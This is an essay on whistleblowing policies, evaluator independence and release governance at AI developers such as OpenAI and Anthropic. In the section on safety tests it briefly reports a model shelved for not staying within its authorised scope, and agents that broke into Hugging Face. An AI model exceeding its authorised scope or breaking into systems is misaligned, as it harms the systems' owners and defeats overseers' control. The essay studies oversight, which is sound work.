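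Anyone covered by the policy can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line", and the company's Compliance team can reply without learning who they are. The earlier version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), also forbade staff to try to identify anyone who reported anonymously, but the main text of the new version does not. Another company rule may still contain the ban, but it was worth keeping in this policy because a manager can often guess who made a report from its contents.

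OpenAI handles a report differently depending on whether it concerns misconduct or AI safety. If an evaluator reports that a colleague falsified a test result before a launch, for example, that is a misconduct report. OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally updates her within 30 days. If she says someone retaliated against her, the company may contact her again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to check how she is being treated.

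Suppose someone at OpenAI thinks a model's safeguards are too weak for release, although everyone ran the tests honestly. The Compliance team treats this as an AI safety concern, consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the team can leave the decision alone. It can also take the matter to senior executives, an internal advisory group or a committee of the board. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation, and the company sets no deadlines for it.

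The review therefore checks how the company made its decision, so a bad decision could pass. For example, a launch would pass if the chief executive had read the evaluator's report and decided to go ahead anyway, because the right person had the right information. One argument for this approach is that a compliance officer is in no position to judge whether a model is safe. But it offers little to an evaluator whose managers have heard her argument and rejected it. Under the NRC's procedure for differing professional opinions, a panel would examine the substance of her argument and a senior official would have to answer her in writing.

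OpenAI's policy defines retaliation broadly, covering dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as a pattern of isolating someone because she raised a concern. However, the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee who gets a poor rating after raising a concern will have to argue that the rating was dishonest, much as she would in court. The policy also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but it doesn't mention refusing lawful work that seems dangerous.

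OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to regulators, law enforcement agencies and legislative bodies such as Congress without telling the company first. The policy mentions journalists only in its appendix for EU countries, which reflects the limited protection that EU law already gives. Independent evaluation groups such as METR are not public authorities, so this part of the policy does not cover reports to them. Such reports could count as misconduct, since OpenAI's examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and unauthorised use of alternative communication channels.

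That combination mattered in OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak and the two colleagues it dismissed with him. Korbak said the company told him he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the policy does not make clear what staff who work with outside evaluators may discuss and how.

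AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 version of its Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI said it was already revising. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive policy at any leading AI company. But AIWI found no way for employees to appeal the outcome or go directly to the board's safety committee. It also warned that the promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable beyond what statutes already require, because American technology companies normally have employees agree in writing to at-will employment.

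The same assessment cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure doesn't establish that, because most people tell their employer before anyone else, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if internal reporting were no riskier. For example, if 95% of all whistleblowers reported internally and they made up 90% of the retaliation cases, their risk would be a little under half that of other whistleblowers.

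### What the other developers publish

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on reporting and retaliation that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial for that reason. Anthropic had already promised in the scaling policy that staff could report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, and that reports about that officer could go to members of the board. This is a more definite route to the board than OpenAI offers. But an evaluator who believes Anthropic is following a scaling policy that is too weak has no breach to report.

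Anthropic also has wider rules on whistleblowing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, Anthropic described some of these rules, including who is covered and how the company protects people who report externally. Anthropic said it planned to publish more, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's in January 2026. Google DeepMind's staff come under the general code of conduct of its parent company, Alphabet. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Meta's code refers to a whistleblowing policy and that the company has an integrity line. Both codes forbid retaliation in general terms, but an outsider cannot learn from either one who would investigate a warning about a dangerous model,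 or whether the board would hear about it.

xAI explained its secrecy in the institute's survey by saying that its policy applies only to xAI employees (Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) prints the answer). OpenAI's policy also applies only to people who work for OpenAI, and publishing it seems to have done the company no harm. At least one developer was more hostile to the idea. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one that has not been named publicly sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

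In a June 2026 copy of AIWI's *AI Companies*, a table covering those five developers and the French company Mistral, only OpenAI has a fully public policy. None of the six publishes outcomes, which matters more because staff could avoid using an excellent policy after seeing a colleague treated badly for trying, or could raise concerns under a vague one because they trust the compliance officer. Even a few figures each year would help outsiders tell these companies apart, such as how many safety concerns staff raised, how many reached the board, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later.

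### Who can overrule an evaluator

A whistleblowing channel is for use when ordinary decision-making has failed. At OpenAI, ordinary decisions about dangerous capabilities follow the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for them and what safeguards it requires. Under the version published in April 2025, a decision about a powerful new model goes through roughly these steps:

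1. Evaluators test the model, and staff report on what it can do and how well the safeguards work.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. He can reject the recommendation or decide without waiting for one.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

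An evaluator can therefore be overruled at several points and never has a vote. OpenAI promises to record the advisory group's decision and its reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, so an evaluator can check whether her result reached the group. But OpenAI does not promise to record her dissent, or to tell the public when the chief executive goes against the group's advice.

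The board committee has the most power. In September 2024 OpenAI said that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. Unlike most of the others, this power rests partly on a promise to a public official. The committee has to hear about a problem before it can use this power, and under the whistleblowing policy the Compliance team decides whether an AI safety concern reaches the committee.

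Anthropic's process in 2025 was broadly similar. Staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the company sought comments from internal and external experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to proceed. If they decided to proceed, they had to send the reports and comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. This helps dissenters because their objections can reach the board through the normal process, though the public would not necessarily see them.

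Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. An evaluator who finds the safeguards inadequate can no longer point to a written rule that calls for a pause and must instead persuade executives that a pause is wise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits.

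Safety tests sometimes stop a release. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Launching a leading model is worth a great deal of money, so the decision is decent evidence that OpenAI's executives take some test results seriously.

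They also had unusually strong reasons to be cautious, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and the company was still dealing with the consequences. More importantly, the press reports say that executives accepted a test result, but don't mention an evaluator who insisted on it while her managers wanted to launch. The case therefore doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated such an evaluator. In a closer case, OpenAI overruled testers who had doubts about GPT-4o.

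### Outside evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators are attractive partly because a developer cannot dismiss people it does not employ. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Koch (2026) writes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea".

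Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access to its offices, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic's employees are supposed to share information with METR, except in categories the company considers especially likely to leak, including the architecture of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

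The exception for architecture covers information that matters for safety. The researchers OpenAI dismissed say they had warned the company about possible new architectures that would make AI systems more capable but harder to understand or control. If a developer adopted such a design, an evaluator under Anthropic's terms might notice that the model had become harder to monitor but be unable to find out why. Still, a written exception is better for employees than an unwritten one, because an Anthropic engineer who knows she may discuss everything except a short list of topics is much less likely to be accused of leaking.

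METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. If that continues, Anthropic will not control the evaluators' salaries, but it will control their access. An evaluation group that depends on that access for its main work has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. The employees who answer the evaluators' questions have the most to lose. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, so an agreement that protects only the evaluators would not cover employees in that role.

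The three former employees worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a broader set of promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. These include commitments on internal controls, a board committee and a partnership with an external auditor or evaluator. The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that hires its own auditor would normally pay the auditor and be free to replace it, and a board committee consists of the company's own directors.

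Financial auditing has the same problem and a partial solution. At companies listed on American stock exchanges, a committee of independent directors must appoint the auditor and set its fee, which limits the influence of the executives whose accounts the auditor checks. If the auditor resigns or the company dismisses it, the company must announce this within four business days and disclose recent disagreements. AI developers could adopt both rules before there is agreement on how safe a model must be, so that executives could not replace a troublesome auditor without public disclosure.

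Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter gives non-retaliation as one example of a healthy "risk culture". This means the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks from its models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and negative evaluations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

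This measure is not limited to people who work in Europe, so it might help an engineer in San Francisco who reports to the EU's AI Office and whom the Whistleblower Directive would not protect. But she could not sue under it. She would depend on the AI Office choosing to act, and the company could argue that non-retaliation is only an example of what the code asks for.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who can remove them | Power over a release |
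|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator on a developer's staff | The developer | Her managers | Reports results and can escalate |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership | Recommends |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | OpenAI | The board | Can delay or halt it |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, on its past practice | METR; Anthropic controls access | None, but can report findings |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | None stated |
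| EU AI Office | The EU | The EU | Can require limits on a model in the EU |

Only the AI Office is independent of the developer in both respects, but it sees much less of a model before release than the others do.

### Confidentiality, executive control and withdrawn promises

One of developers' two main arguments for keeping these decisions to themselves is the need for secrecy. In the post that accompanied its new policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It says the technology's importance for national security is a reason to keep forbidding employees to reveal trade secrets, except where the law protects such disclosures. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic supported SB 53.

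The other argument is that somebody has to decide. OpenAI notes in its policy that people can disagree about safety in good faith, and that resolving these disagreements often takes a lot of context. If each of 50 evaluators could block a release, and each independently had a 2% chance of mistakenly objecting to a safe one, about 64% of safe releases would be blocked. No company could work like that, and patients or customers waiting for a better product would also lose out.

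The calculation is a good argument against giving every evaluator a veto, but not against answering each objection in writing or telling the board how many evaluators objected. A single objection from the 50 evaluators could easily be a mistake, but if 12 of them object, something is probably wrong and the directors ought to know.

Critics reply that a company can withdraw a voluntary policy just when it is needed. Karl Koch, who leads AIWI, wrote in an opinion piece with two co-authors that under self-policing a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Some evidence supports the critics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest developers had weakened key commitments as their models became more powerful. Anthropic, for example, abandoned its pledge to pause. OpenAI's Preparedness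 Framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, which is when an evaluator would be under the most pressure to approve a launch.

Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from requiring independent evaluations of AI models. Anthropic had already promised such evaluations voluntarily, so the bill would have helped keep them voluntary. Wiblin criticizes the draft but accepts that Anthropic had some reason to fear a hostile administration with too much power over it. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state law and let states set standards for evaluators.

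The critics' argument is weaker than it was before 2026, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes for catastrophic risks. The developer may still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can no longer quietly drop a safety rule just before a launch and claim that the rule never applied. But these duties do not cover a promise to embed METR's staff, or most of what OpenAI says about how it will treat people who raise concerns.

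Developers could make those promises harder to withdraw by putting them into employment contracts. At present they tend to put restrictions on staff in contracts and protections for staff in policies. Changing a contract takes a formal amendment, so Google's British researchers are still bound on paper by a clause that the company no longer gives to new hires, but OpenAI can revise its policy on raising concerns at any time. If the evaluator's contract repeated the promise not to retaliate, she could sue for breach of contract even if no whistleblower law covered her report.
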